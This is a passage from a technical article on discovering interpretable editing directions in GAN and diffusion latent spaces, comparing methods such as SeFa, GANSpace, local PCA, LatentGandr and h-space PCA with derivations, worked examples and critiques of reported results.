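Wang and Ponce tested whether later layers in BigGAN undo what the first one does. They found that later layers also strongly amplified the directions that the first few layers amplified most. This agreement disappeared when they shuffled the weights within each layer, so training had evidently produced it. That helps to explain why such a shallow calculation works.

SeFa misses some obvious properties. In ProgGAN, its best direction for eyeglasses was the same as its direction for gender. Moving along that direction changed a classifier's gender score by 0.55 but its eyeglasses score by only 0.09. A supervised direction changed the eyeglasses score by 0.24, though it also changed the gender score by 0.37. According to the SeFa paper, eyeglasses are too small a variation to rank highly. That seems to depend on the generator, since SeFa did find a direction in StyleGAN that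 removes glasses from photographs.

### When SeFa and GANSpace agree

SeFa uses only weights and GANSpace uses only samples, but in a GAN with a Gaussian z and a linear first layer they find the same directions. To see why, write the layer's effect in terms of its singular vectors:

Aq_k = σ_k p_k and Aᵀp_k = σ_k q_k.

Here the q_k are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of z, the p_k are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of activations, and the σ_k are the singular values. The procedure that Härkönen and colleagues used for BigGAN then goes as follows:

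1. The covariance matrix of z is the identity, so the covariance matrix of the activations y is AAᵀ. Its eigenvectors are the p_k, with variances σ_k². These are the principal components.
2. The mean of y is b, so the coordinate of a sample on component k is x_k = p_kᵀ(y − b) = σ_k q_kᵀz.
3. With averages E in place of sums, the regression back to z gives u_k = E[x_k z] / E[x_k²] = σ_k q_k / σ_k² = q_k / σ_k.

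The regressed direction u_k therefore points along q_k. Multiplying q_k by A and then by Aᵀ gives σ_k² q_k, so q_k is also the k-th eigenvector that SeFa finds. The two directions can differ only in sign, unless two singular values are equal. In the earlier example with four codes, the coordinate 2z₁ + z₂ corresponds to A = (2, 1), with σ = √5 and q = (2, 1)/√5, so the formula gives q/σ = (0.4, 0.2), as before.

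The directions of greatest spread are also the directions of greatest effect here because z is isotropic, so the activations vary more along one direction than another only if A amplifies that direction more.

This reasoning fails in StyleGAN. GANSpace uses the eigenvectors of C, the covariance matrix of the w vectors, which depends on the mapping network, while SeFa uses those of AᵀA, which depends on the layers after it. The two matrices may have different eigenvectors, or the same ones in a different order. In the two-axis example, C is diag(4, 1) and AᵀA is diag(1, 9), so the order is reversed. PCA on the activations Aw + b would not restore the agreement, because their covariance matrix, ACAᵀ, depends on both the spread of w and the effect of A.

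Normalising the weights can also break the agreement. Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, note that implementations of SeFa usually normalise A by its L2 norm (ordinary vector length). Dividing the whole matrix by one number would leave the directions unchanged, but scaling each row to length 1 can change them, because a row's length measures how strongly one unit of the layer responds to the code. For example, scaling the rows of A = diag(1, 3) gives the identity matrix, which stretches all directions equally.

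Zhang and Schomaker link the methods in another way. They compare AᵀA with the covariance matrix of the rows of A, and conclude that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights. They put the remaining difference down to normalisation. Part of that difference comes from the mean row m, which PCA subtracts and SeFa does not. For a matrix with d rows and row covariance C_A,

AᵀA = (d − 1)C_A + d·mmᵀ.

If the rows of A share a large mean, it can shift SeFa's top direction towards that mean. The match with GANSpace does not rely on the mean being negligible, because the activations of an isotropic z depend on AᵀA without the mean subtracted from the rows.

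They tested the claim on DiverGAN, a text-to-image model, using 10,000 samples of the first layer's activations for GANSpace. SeFa, GANSpace and PCA on the weights gave almost identical directions for the first four components, though some had opposite signs. The derivation predicts this agreement because DiverGAN has a Gaussian z and a linear first layer, but the result provides little evidence about StyleGAN.

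On StyleGAN faces, where the directions do differ, neither method is consistently better. The SeFa paper reports that people preferred its edits to GANSpace's in 59 percent of cases. *LatentCLR* (2021) describes a third group's comparison, which moved faces away from "smile" and scored the results with a classifier. GANSpace lowered the average score from 0.74 to 0.05, but SeFa only to 0.50. In the human ranking in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, SeFa matched the paper's new method on gender, and GANSpace matched it on head rotation.

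### Self-attention weights in diffusion models

*Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing* (Anand, Vali and colleagues, 2025) extended SeFa to diffusion models. Many of these models contain self-attention layers, in which each position in the image collects information from all the others. Such a layer multiplies a matrix Z, which has one row of features per position, by three weight matrices to get queries Q = ZW_Q, keys K = ZW_K and values V = ZW_V. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value the first receives.

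Anand and colleagues asked which small shift n of the features changes the layer's output most. The answer normally depends on Z, but they assumed that the features are "whitened", meaning that their covariance matrix is close to the identity. They then took the eigenvectors of

W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V,

which is what SeFa would compute from the three matrices stacked together. To edit an image, they add one of these vectors to the features during the noisier half of the denoising process, between 80 and 50 percent of the total number of steps.

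The derivation is loose in places. The term for the values first appears as W_V W_Vᵀ, but the final formula uses W_VᵀW_V, which generally has different eigenvectors. The first form is correct because Anand and colleagues define their matrices with one position per row, and the query and key terms should have the same form. They also assume that the matrix of attention weights times its own transpose is the identity. Since the weights are never negative and each row adds up to 1, this requires every position to attend to exactly one position, and no two to attend to the same one. Whitening the features does not guarantee this.

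The results are good all the same. Anand and colleagues tested 15 directions on 100 faces each and compared their method with four others, among them Pullback, which uses a Jacobian to find directions in h-space, the activations at the network's narrowest layer. Pullback was the closest competitor on all four measures:

| | Self-attention weights | Pullback |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity to the original | 0.92 | 0.90 |
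| Pixel similarity to the original | 28.5 dB | 26.8 dB |
| Similarity of identity | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Match with the intended change | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Editing time | 3 s | 80 s |

Edits that change little score well on three of these measures, so the match with the intended change is the most informative. Anand and colleagues report a time saving of 60 percent, but their figures imply about 96 percent, even against the fastest competitor, which took 79 seconds. They did not compare the eigenvectors with random directions or with PCA on the same features, so it is hard to tell how much of the quality comes from the choice of direction and how much from editing at this layer and these steps.

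### Directions that a classifier can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko used neither spread nor effect. Their method trains two things together, a set of K directions and an image network called the reconstructor, while the generator stays fixed. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a random code z, one of the directions d_k, and a shift ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate two images, G(z) and G(z + εd_k).
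3. Show the reconstructor both images and have it guess which direction was used and how large the shift was.
4. Adjust the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the loss, which is the classification error (cross-entropy) for k plus 0.25 times the absolute error in ε.

Directions with overlapping effects are hard to tell apart, so training makes their effects more distinct. In a model of handwritten digits, one direction at first changed which digit appeared, but by the end of training it changed only the stroke thickness. In BigGAN, the method found a direction that turns the background white without changing the object. Voynov and Babenko used this direction to make training data for a network that separates objects from their backgrounds.

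The loss also has solutions that are useless for editing. When Voynov and Babenko put no limit on the length of the directions, some grew very long. A huge shift makes almost every code produce the same image, which the reconstructor easily recognises. They therefore fixed each direction's length at 1, and in some models also required the directions to be perpendicular. Without the penalty for errors in ε, some directions still turned every picture into the same one. With a very large penalty, the directions became alike, and many of them zoomed the image.

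To compare distinguishability with interpretability, Voynov and Babenko asked 11 people to judge whether each direction consistently affected a single, easily interpreted factor. They also trained reconstructors on random directions and on the coordinate axes of z.

| | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor accuracy, random | 85% | 60% | 76% |
| Reconstructor accuracy, coordinate axes | 89% | 82% | 66% |
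| Reconstructor accuracy, learned | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Judged interpretable, random | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| Judged interpretable, coordinate axes | 0% | 22% | 66% |
| Judged interpretable, learned | 26% | 30% | 69% |

The learned directions scored highest on both reconstructor accuracy and interpretability in every model, but the two measures often diverged. The reconstructor identified 85 percent of the random shifts in anime faces, although people found none of those directions interpretable. For celebrity faces, training raised accuracy by 30 percentage points and interpretability by one. In BigGAN, the coordinate axes were harder for the reconstructor to tell apart than random directions but far easier for people to interpret. The reconstructor can learn to recognise a messy combination of changes if the combination is always the same. Training may also favour a crude change, such as zooming,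 over a subtle one that people would find more useful.

Distinguishability and effect overlap, since a classifier cannot recognise a change that barely shows. Wang and Ponce examined the directions that Voynov and Babenko had found and named in ProgGAN. All of these directions changed the image faster than random ones did, and each lined up with one to three of the top 60 eigenvectors. In *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2021) combined the two criteria in a search over the generator's weights instead of its latent codes. They first found the weight changes with the greatest perceptual effect, then looked within that set for combinations that a reconstructor could tell apart. The resulting edits include changing the size of a car's wheels and the length of a nose.

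### A test with known factors

These comparisons depend on classifiers and human judges because photographs of faces don't come with a list of the factors behind them. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, instead trained StyleGAN2 on four standard image collections, each with three to nine known factors. They found ten directions in W space with each method and trained an encoder to predict an image's coordinates along them. They then calculated how much information each coordinate carried about each factor.

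Their score, the mutual information gap, is the difference in informativeness between the two coordinates most informative about a factor, averaged over the factors. It would be 1 if each factor were fully captured by a single coordinate of its own.

| Method | Criterion | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | Spread | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| SeFa | Effect on the style layers | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
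| Jacobian | Effect on deeper layers | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| Voynov and Babenko | Distinguishability | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |

Each method based on spread or effect ranks first in at least one comparison, but GANSpace's lead on Cars3D is well within the variation between runs. The Jacobian method's results varied more than those of GANSpace and SeFa. Khrulkov and colleagues computed the Jacobian method's directions at a single code, the mapping network's output for z = 0.

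The distinguishability method comes last on three of the four collections. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest this is partly because the method does not rank its directions, so they could not search for many and keep the best ten. Voynov and Babenko's own results support this explanation. In BigGAN, the share of directions that people could interpret rose from 30 percent with 15 directions to 69 percent with 120.

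Directions of greatest effect have their clearest advantage over directions of greatest spread on Isaac3D, where SeFa scores more than twice as high as GANSpace. But that result comes from a single trained generator, while the scores for the other three collections are averages over eight.

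## Global and local components, and how far a straight path can go

Every method in that comparison used one set of directions for all of W space, even the Jacobian method, whose directions depend on the starting code. One set is enough if the codes form a stretched cloud, because the cloud's long axis points the same way wherever a traversal starts. If the codes lie along a curved surface, a direction fitted to the whole surface can point away from it at most starting points.

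### A straight line through an arc

Take five codes on a circle of radius 10, one at the top and the others 30 and 60 degrees to either side:

(−8.66, 5), (−5, 8.66), (0, 10), (5, 8.66), (8.66, 5).

Their mean is (0, 7.46). The variance is 40 horizontally and 4.29 vertically, and the covariance is zero because the arc is symmetric. The first component is therefore horizontal and explains 90 percent of the variance. It runs parallel to the chord between the two end codes, so a traversal that starts at the left end follows the chord to the right end. Halfway there it is at (0, 5), 5 units from the nearest point on the arc. A traversal from the mean starts 2.54 units below the arc, and a move of two standard deviations to the right ends 4.69 units outside it.

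Components like this one, computed from codes sampled over the whole latent space, are global. Local components come only from the codes in one neighbourhood. For three codes at 20, 30 and 40 degrees to the right of the top, the first component is the tangent to the circle at 30 degrees, and it explains 99.7 percent of their variance. Steps to the right from the middle code then end at these distances from the circle:

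| Step length | Along the local component | Along the global component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 2.49 |

The local component's error grows roughly with the square of the step length, while the global component's error grows roughly in proportion to the step length. A local component therefore allows longer steps, but it is a straight line, so it eventually leaves the arc too.

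Real codes do not trace such a clear arc. In the example, the horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one, but in the StyleGAN2 face model, pairs of principal coordinates are almost independent. The codes therefore cannot form a thin arc in the plane of any two global components, though their distribution could still curve across many coordinates at once.

### How far the sliders go

Härkönen and colleagues found that the first ten or so components of the face model produce realistic images only between −2 and 2 standard deviations. These include head rotation, E(v₁, 0–2), and a control for lightness and background, E(v₈, 5). Later components can have wider ranges. Face roundness, E(v₃₇, 0–4), can go from −20 to 20 with a truncation parameter of 0.7, which means that the program moves codes towards the mean until they are at 70 percent of their original distance from it.

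A slider position of 20 is 20 standard deviations from the mean. If the coordinate followed a bell curve exactly, random sampling would produce a value beyond ±20 about once in 10⁸⁸ codes. The generator still produces a believable face at that position. Härkönen and colleagues concluded that restricting codes to two standard deviations would be very conservative.

The distance an edit moves w probably matters more than how rarely the mapping network produces the resulting w. The generator's output depends only on w, so rarity has no direct effect on the picture. If v₃₇ had a hundredth of the first component's variance, its standard deviation would be a tenth as long, and moving 20 standard deviations along it would cover the same distance in W space as moving 2 along the first. The generator may also respond less to a given distance along v₃₇. Restricting the edit to five layers may help,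 but it can't be the whole explanation, since head rotation uses only three layers and still fails beyond 2 standard deviations.

Standard deviations are therefore a convenient unit for a slider but a poor way to set its limits. A limit of two standard deviations suits the early components but is stricter than necessary for face roundness. The ranges come from inspecting images, and Härkönen and colleagues give figures for only a few edits, so these figures are not a rule for predicting the range of a new component.

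Images can also change abruptly along a path that stays among ordinary codes. *Counting Phases and Faces Using Bayesian Thermodynamic Integration* (2022) describes a flat slice through three random codes of StyleGAN3. A second network learned to estimate an image's position on the slice, and its estimates show how quickly the images change across it. They revealed two diagonal lines where the identity of the face changed sharply. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) reports similar boundaries in the latent space of diffusion models.

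### Following the codes in W space

One explanation for the breakdown at long distances is that the path leaves the set of w vectors that the mapping network can produce. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, tested this idea with local components. ("Manifold" is the general term for a curved surface of any dimension.)

The local principal components can be computed without sampling a neighbourhood. For small changes to a code z, the mapping network acts like a linear layer whose matrix is its Jacobian J at z. As with BigGAN's first layer, the principal components of the nearby w vectors are therefore the eigenvectors of JJᵀ, which are also the left singular vectors of J. Unlike the matrix of BigGAN's first layer, J changes from code to code. The calculation takes about 0.05 seconds per code.

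Choi and colleagues moved 10,000 face codes by distances of up to 12 in W space and calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real ones. Short moves along the first and second directions of GANSpace and SeFa gave low scores, but the scores rose sharply as the moves got longer. Moves of the same length along local components gave much lower scores.

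They also tried curved paths, which they built in short pieces:

1. Compute the local components at the current code and choose one to follow.
2. Move z by a small amount along the matching right singular vector of J, and pass the new z through the mapping network.
3. Recompute the local components at the new w.
4. Continue along the component closest to the previous direction, reversing its sign if necessary.

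The images along these paths were even more stable. In another test, a straight path towards "old" soon added wrinkles and then ruined the face, while curved paths guided by the same direction produced varied, realistic older faces.

These results fit the explanation, but they leave two gaps. First, FID at a fixed distance does not account for how much the picture changes, so a direction that changes it less will usually score better. Second, every w on the curved path comes from some z, so the path stays within the mapping network's output, but it can still drift towards values of z that the prior almost never produces.

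### LatentGandr, step by step

Li and colleagues built the LatentGandr interface around local components. Its first task is to decide how large a neighbourhood can be. Fukunaga and Olsen introduced a local form of PCA for estimating dimension in 1971, but it works at one fixed neighbourhood size that the user has to find, according to *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018). LatentGandr uses multiscale singular value decomposition (MSVD), which repeats the analysis at many sizes and tracks how the spread along each component grows:

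1. Around each sampled code, take all the other codes within a radius r, and compute the spread (standard deviation) along each principal component of this neighbourhood.
2. Average the spreads over all the centres, and repeat for many values of r.
3. Classify the components by growth. Spread along the surface grows in proportion to r, spread caused by curvature grows with r², and noise stays roughly flat.
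4. At large radii, discard each component whose spread rises too slowly. Then fit a quadratic curve to each of the others and discard those with a clearly positive squared term. The number left is the estimated dimension.
5. Find the range of radii in which noise is low and curvature is still small, and use the largest radius in that range.

The arc shows why the growth rates differ. For codes 10 degrees to either side of a central code, the spread is 1.42 along the tangent and 0.072 at right angles to it. For codes 20 degrees to either side, the figures are 2.79 and 0.28. Doubling the neighbourhood roughly doubles the spread along the tangent and quadruples the spread at right angles to it. Random noise in a third dimension would have the same spread in both neighbourhoods.

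The test for slow growth in step 4 compares the slope of a component's spread with ε·σ/r, where σ is the spread at the largest radius r and ε is a threshold set in advance. The slope is σ/r if the spread grows in proportion to the radius and zero if the spread is flat, so ε sets how close to flat the spread must be for its growth to count as slow.

Once it has a radius, the program picks a random code and draws a ball of that radius around it. It picks the next centre from the codes that no ball yet covers, and continues until every code is in at least one ball. Balls that share codes count as neighbours. The program then runs PCA separately in each ball.

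The user sees a map with one thumbnail per ball, generated from the average code inside it. Choosing a thumbnail opens a set of image grids, each made using the two-way formula with that ball's components and standard deviations. The first grid varies local components 1 and 2, the next varies 3 and 4, and so on. Clicking a picture selects its code. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off in which using fewer components per ball means fewer controls on the screen but more balls to cover the space.

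*Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) points out that parts of the fitted plane may have no data nearby, even if the fitting error is small at several scales and the components barely turn from one scale to the next. The codes can all lie close to the plane and still leave holes in it. This weakness of the method matters for generating new images, because an image grid fills those holes with generated pictures.

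### What the local components gained

Li and colleagues tested the method on a StyleGAN2 model of wild animal faces, where MSVD gave an estimated dimension of 5. The animals probably vary in more than five ways. The researchers used six local components in one test and eight in another, and the human face model needed about 100 global components before nearly all the details returned.

In the same analysis, Li and colleagues report no significant curvature among the dimensions, although curvature is one of their main reasons for preferring local components. If the surface is nearly flat, one global plane should follow it about as well as many local ones. Averaging the spreads over all the centres could hide curvature that exists only in a few regions. The local components might also help for a different reason, such as different animals occupying different parts of the space, but the spectrum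 alone is not enough to tell.

Li and colleagues projected each code onto a set of components and measured the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the projection and the original. Their main numerical result is that six local components gave smaller errors than eight global ones.

Much of that advantage follows from the method. Each ball has its own mean and axes, so 50 balls with six components each would use 50 means and 300 directions, compared with one mean and eight directions for global PCA. Within a ball, PCA finds the plane with the smallest squared error for those particular codes, so six global components could never do better there. Even with no components, replacing each code by the centre of its ball would leave an error no larger than the radius. A ball with seven codes or fewer would give no error with six components, because seven points always fit in a six-dimensional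 plane. The comparison would be more informative about the latent space if it used new codes that were not used to compute the components, and if both methods stored the same number of vectors.

A second comparison has a similar limitation. Distances between codes in the same neighbourhood were smaller with local PCA than with global PCA or UMAP, a nonlinear method for mapping data. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that local PCA preserves local structure better. However, two codes in a ball can't be further apart than its diameter, and projecting them onto a few components can't move them further apart, so the distances can be small without being accurate.

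In their introduction, Li and colleagues announce a test of how far the codes that people choose lie from the data, as a proxy for the risk of "hallucination", by which they mean unreliable output. This would be the most relevant measurement for this section, but their results section doesn't report these distances, so the claim that local components reduce hallucination rests on the geometric argument rather than a measurement.

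In the study where 15 students recreated animal pictures, Li and colleagues compared LatentGandr with GANSlider, which gives every global component a slider and a strip of preview images. Both interfaces offered eight components, and the students recreated the same six random faces with each. They had about 30 minutes of training, used the interfaces in random order, and had no time limit for each picture. Each recreation's score was its distance from the target in W space.

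The students were similarly accurate with LatentGandr but needed more interactions and more time. Li and colleagues also noticed that LatentGandr's picture sometimes looked closer to the target even though its code was further away. They show one example, but nobody outside the team rated the pictures, so this only suggests that the distance between codes doesn't fully capture how similar the pictures look.

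This study does not support the conclusion that LatentGandr outperforms methods based on global PCA. It also does not isolate the effect of local components, since the students switched from sliders to a map and grids as well. They may have spent the extra time searching the map for the right neighbourhood, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can become tedious. The students did find the map a clearer way to choose a starting point, and some suggested using it first and sliders afterwards.

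### Measuring whether local directions agree

Choosing between global and local components would be easier with a measure of how much the local ones vary. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) proposed one, called Distortion, in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*.

The first step is to decide how many local components to compare. The mapping network's singular values fall quickly in W space, and the 150th is about half a percent of the first. The codes therefore form something like a thin sheet with a little thickness in every direction, and its dimension depends on how much thickness counts as noise. Choi and colleagues discard the smallest singular values, then test the rest against the largest value expected from pure noise. At one face code, this gave 44 dimensions with their strictest cut-off and estimates above 200 with no cut-off.

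The result was checked by moving a code a distance of 2 along each local component and searching for the z whose w was closest to the new position. The remaining gap was small for the leading components and grew steadily for later ones, so the mapping network's output extends further along the leading components than along later ones.

This finding seems to conflict with the slider ranges. If leaving the surface were what ruined an image, later components should allow only the shortest moves, at least when measured in distance. Härkönen and colleagues found that later components allow moves of more standard deviations, although their components are global and their unit is different. Both results may hold because the generator responds weakly to later components. The same local analysis showed that images change less along them, so a code could be well off the surface and still give a good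 image. *FLUID* (2025) suggests another way this could happen in a diffusion model's h-space, where the codes form a thin shell. Straight edits leave the shell, but later normalisation steps may pull the codes back onto it.

To calculate Distortion, Choi and colleagues take the space spanned by the leading k local components at each of two codes. If the columns of M and M′ are those components, the singular values σᵢ of MᵀM′ give k angles between the spaces, θᵢ = arccos σᵢ. The distance between the spaces is

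d = √((θ₁² + … + θ_k²)/k).

With one component per code, this is simply the angle between two lines. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Average d over pairs of codes drawn at random from the whole space.
2. Average d over pairs of close codes, whose z vectors are 0.1 apart.
3. Divide the first average by the second.

A ratio near 1 means that local directions differ no more across the whole space than between close neighbours. On an arc of 120 degrees, tangents at two random points differ by 40 degrees on average, while those at close points hardly differ, so the ratio is large. But a ratio near 1 could also come from a space where directions vary erratically even between close neighbours, and no global set of components would suit such a space.

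Choi and colleagues tested Distortion on the successive layers of StyleGAN2's mapping network, the last of which gives W space. For each layer, they compared the FID of images moved along the first GANSpace component with that of images moved along the first local component. The difference measures how much more the global component degrades image quality. Across three models, its correlation with Distortion was 0.98, 0.81 and 0.70. Each correlation was computed from at most eight layers, and with eight points 0.70 falls just short of the usual 5 percent significance threshold, but all three correlations are positive.

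Layer 7 and W space had the lowest Distortion, which helps explain why global PCA works comparatively well in W space. Layer 7 was slightly better in StyleGAN2. An edit that opened the mouth also lengthened the nose in W space, but not in layer 7. On a grid of the first two GANSpace components, W space and the most distorted layer both produced artefacts in a corner, while layer 7 did not. The corners of a two-way grid are particularly risky because two moves that are each within a safe range add up to a longer one.

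Distortion was less closely related to how well directions separate factors. Choi and colleagues compared it with a supervised score based on 40 facial attributes. The two were strongly related in StyleGAN and one version of StyleGAN2, but only moderately in the standard StyleGAN2. They point out that Distortion compares the spaces the components span, not the individual components. Two codes could share the same 44-dimensional space and still have different axes within it.

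Other studies differ on how consistent local components are across W space. Choi, Lee and colleagues had earlier found that local components at two random codes differed much more than those at close codes, but less than two random sets of axes. The GANSpace components captured part of what the local ones had in common. Wang and Ponce found greater consistency when they measured effects on the image instead of the spread of codes. They took all the eigenvectors at one code, including those that barely change the image, and measured their effects at another code. They then compared these effects with the second code's eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.87 to 0.89 in the W spaces of their StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 models, and 0.64 to 0.73 in Z.

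These findings can both be right. Choi, Lee and colleagues analysed how the mapping network spreads out the codes, while Wang and Ponce analysed how the generator responds to them. The correlation also covers effects that range over several orders of magnitude, so it can be high because directions roughly keep their relative strength from code to code, even if the direction that turns the head at one code also changes the hair at another.

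### When a direction loses its common meaning

Someone who has worked out that the global component v₁ turns the head can apply it to any face. Local components have to be interpreted separately in each neighbourhood. The first component in a neighbourhood of lions and the first in a neighbourhood of foxes come from separate calculations, so they may change different things, or the same thing with opposite signs. Naming all the components in 50 neighbourhoods with eight components each would mean inspecting 400 directions. Someone who finds an edit in one neighbourhood would also have to look for its counterpart in the next.

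Matching each component to the most similar one nearby, as in the curved paths, helps along a single route, but it cannot always give consistent labels on a curved surface. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole, without turning it relative to the ground, it ends up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. Similarly, a direction matched step by step around a loop in latent space can return as a different direction.

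Another option is to average many local sets of directions into a single global set, as *Finding the global semantic representation in GAN through Frechet Mean* (2022) proposes. The method finds the space with the smallest total squared distance to the local spaces, then chooses axes within it in a similar way. This restores a common meaning where the local directions largely agree. On the arc, however, the average of the tangents is horizontal, which is the same global component that caused the original problem.

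In PolyGandr, Li and colleagues went back to one steering direction for the whole space and treated it as an approximation that users can correct. Their age direction, the difference between old and young faces, worked for both a man and a woman, but near the far end of the woman's path, her face also began to look male. Adjusting the mix of young faces that defined the direction removed most of this effect, but the user had to notice it first.

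A classifier can keep the meaning of an edit, such as "older", fixed while its direction changes from place to place in the latent space. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, trained small networks to predict attributes such as age from the latent code. At each step, the program follows the gradient of the chosen attribute, leaving out the entries of the code that most affect other attributes. Somebody has to choose the attribute and label examples of it, although 30 examples per class were enough.

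Chen and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it changed the intended attribute and left three others unchanged. For age, their method succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for InterFaceGAN and less than 1 percent for GANSpace. The test was strict because all the images started close to the point where a classifier's label would change, so a slight side effect could count as a failure. GANSpace's straight paths explain little of its low score, because InterFaceGAN also follows a straight path, in a fixed direction learned from labels.

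## Principal directions in diffusion models

PCA needs one vector per image. In StyleGAN, that vector is w, but a diffusion model has no obvious counterpart. Its starting noise is isotropic, and the picture forms over many steps, each with its own noisy image and activations.

Different steps also settle different parts of the picture. A formula that Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, use to guide image generation helps to explain why. At high noise, a diffusion network behaves much like a denoiser built from the principal components of the training images. Let μ be the mean training image, v_j the components, ν_j their variances and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Given x, a clean image plus noise, this denoiser returns

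D(x) = μ + Σ_j [ν_j / (ν_j + σ²)] · v_jᵀ(x − μ) · v_j.

The optimal linear denoiser keeps the fraction ν_j/(ν_j + σ²) of each principal coordinate, where ν_j is the component's variance and σ is the noise level. At σ = 20, it keeps half of a component with variance 400 and 1 percent of one with variance 4. At σ = 2, it keeps 99 percent of the first and half of the second. In photographs, the components with the most variance are broad patterns of light and dark, so these appear first and the details follow. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) found the same order in image editing, where edits at early steps changed coarse attributes and edits at late steps changed fine detail.

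Researchers have computed principal components from the network's activations, from features that a second network extracts from the images, and from gradients that connect the images to the prompt.

### PCA in h-space

Many diffusion models denoise images with a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry detail directly from the first half of the network to the second. The activations at the narrowest layer at step t form a vector h_t, and h-space consists of these vectors over all steps.

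*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) adopted h-space from Kwon, Jeong and Uh. They had found that the same offset in h-space has the same effect on different images, that a larger offset has a stronger effect, and that offsets for different attributes can be added together. Haas and colleagues worked mainly with a model of celebrity faces. Its narrowest layer has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers per step. The image has six times as many numbers, so over seven or more steps h-space is larger than the image.

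Their PCA procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a set of random images and save h_t for each one at every step.
2. Run incremental PCA on these vectors, separately for each step.
3. Join the j-th component from every step into a single direction, v_j.
4. To edit a picture, generate it again with the same random noise, and add γ times the matching part of v_j to the activations at each step.

The slider γ sets the strength at all steps at once. The offsets also compound, because a change to h_t alters the next noisy image, which the network uses to compute the next activations.

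On faces, the method found directions for pose, age, gender and smile. Haas and colleagues compared moves along the first two components with equally long moves in random directions. The components changed pose and gender, while the random moves barely changed the image. This contrast is partly due to size, since a random vector in 32,768 dimensions has only about 1/181 of its length along any given component. But when they lengthened the random moves, the image only deteriorated. They judged all this by eye, as in most of the early GAN work.

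The components were harder to interpret in models trained on pictures of churches and bedrooms. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the pictures, which are less uniformly arranged than portraits.

An h-space code only partly determines the image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two faces and kept the noise the same, gender and other high-level features switched but the backgrounds stayed. Traversing h-space can therefore miss features that reach the image through the skip connections.

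It's also hard to say when a traversal has left the normal range, because nobody knows the distribution of h-space activations. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts Voynov and Babenko's method of learning directions that a network can tell apart. Because the distribution was unknown, training on handwritten digits at first turned every picture into a fixed, meaningless pattern. Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding a discriminator that penalises unrealistic images. PCA at least gives a standard deviation for each component, though this is only a rough guide to how far a slider can go.

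### One component over many steps

Joining components by rank assumes that component j means the same thing at every step, which PCA does not guarantee. Suppose pose has variance 9 at an early step and 3 at a late one, while age has variance 4 at both. The joined first component then follows pose early on and age later. The sign of each component is also arbitrary. If the sign of a pose component flips halfway through, the early offsets turn the head left and the later ones turn it right.

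Haas and colleagues do not describe a way to match components or their signs between denoising steps. Their clean edits suggest that the leading components kept their order and sign over most of the steps that matter for pose and age. PCA software often fixes signs by a convention, such as making the largest entry positive, which would help keep the signs consistent if the components change slowly from step to step.

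Park and colleagues give a reason to expect that directions will be harder to match across images at late steps. They computed the Jacobian from the noisy image to h-space and examined its eigenvalue spectrum, which measures how strongly h-space responds to each direction. At the start of generation, a few directions dominated, and these matched well across images. Closer to the finished image, the spectrum flattened, and it became difficult to define directions that work for all images. A flat spectrum makes matching by rank unreliable because small disturbances can reorder components with nearly equal eigenvalues.

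Wang and colleagues compared activation directions across noise levels in a model that generates small pictures from ten classes. The directions at low noise were similar to those at intermediate noise but not to those at high noise. This is evidence that a direction does not have the same meaning at every step, but it may overstate the problem for PCA. Wang and colleagues measured activations from photographs with added noise, and at high noise these activations contained almost no information about the class. Activations recorded while the model generated its own images, as in Haas and colleagues' procedure, contained such information even at high noise.

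A joint PCA would remove the need for matching. It would join each image's activations from all steps into one long vector, so that each component covered every step with consistent signs. The vectors would have 1.6 million entries for 50 steps, but PCA on n images can work from an n by n matrix of inner products. Steps with larger activations would have more influence on the result.

### Finding eyes and mouths with the Jacobian

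Haas and colleagues saw no local changes other than the smile among the principal components. None closed the eyes, for example. Closed eyes are rare in portraits, so PCA would rank them low even if the generator could draw them well.

Haas and colleagues therefore also searched by effect. At a given step, the network predicts the noise ε from the noisy image x_t and the activations h_t, and the predicted clean image is

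P = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t,

where α_t sets the proportion of image to noise. With x_t held fixed, P changes only through ε, multiplied by a constant. The directions in h-space that change the predicted noise most are therefore also the ones that change the predicted picture most. They are the top right singular vectors of J, the Jacobian of ε with respect to h_t.

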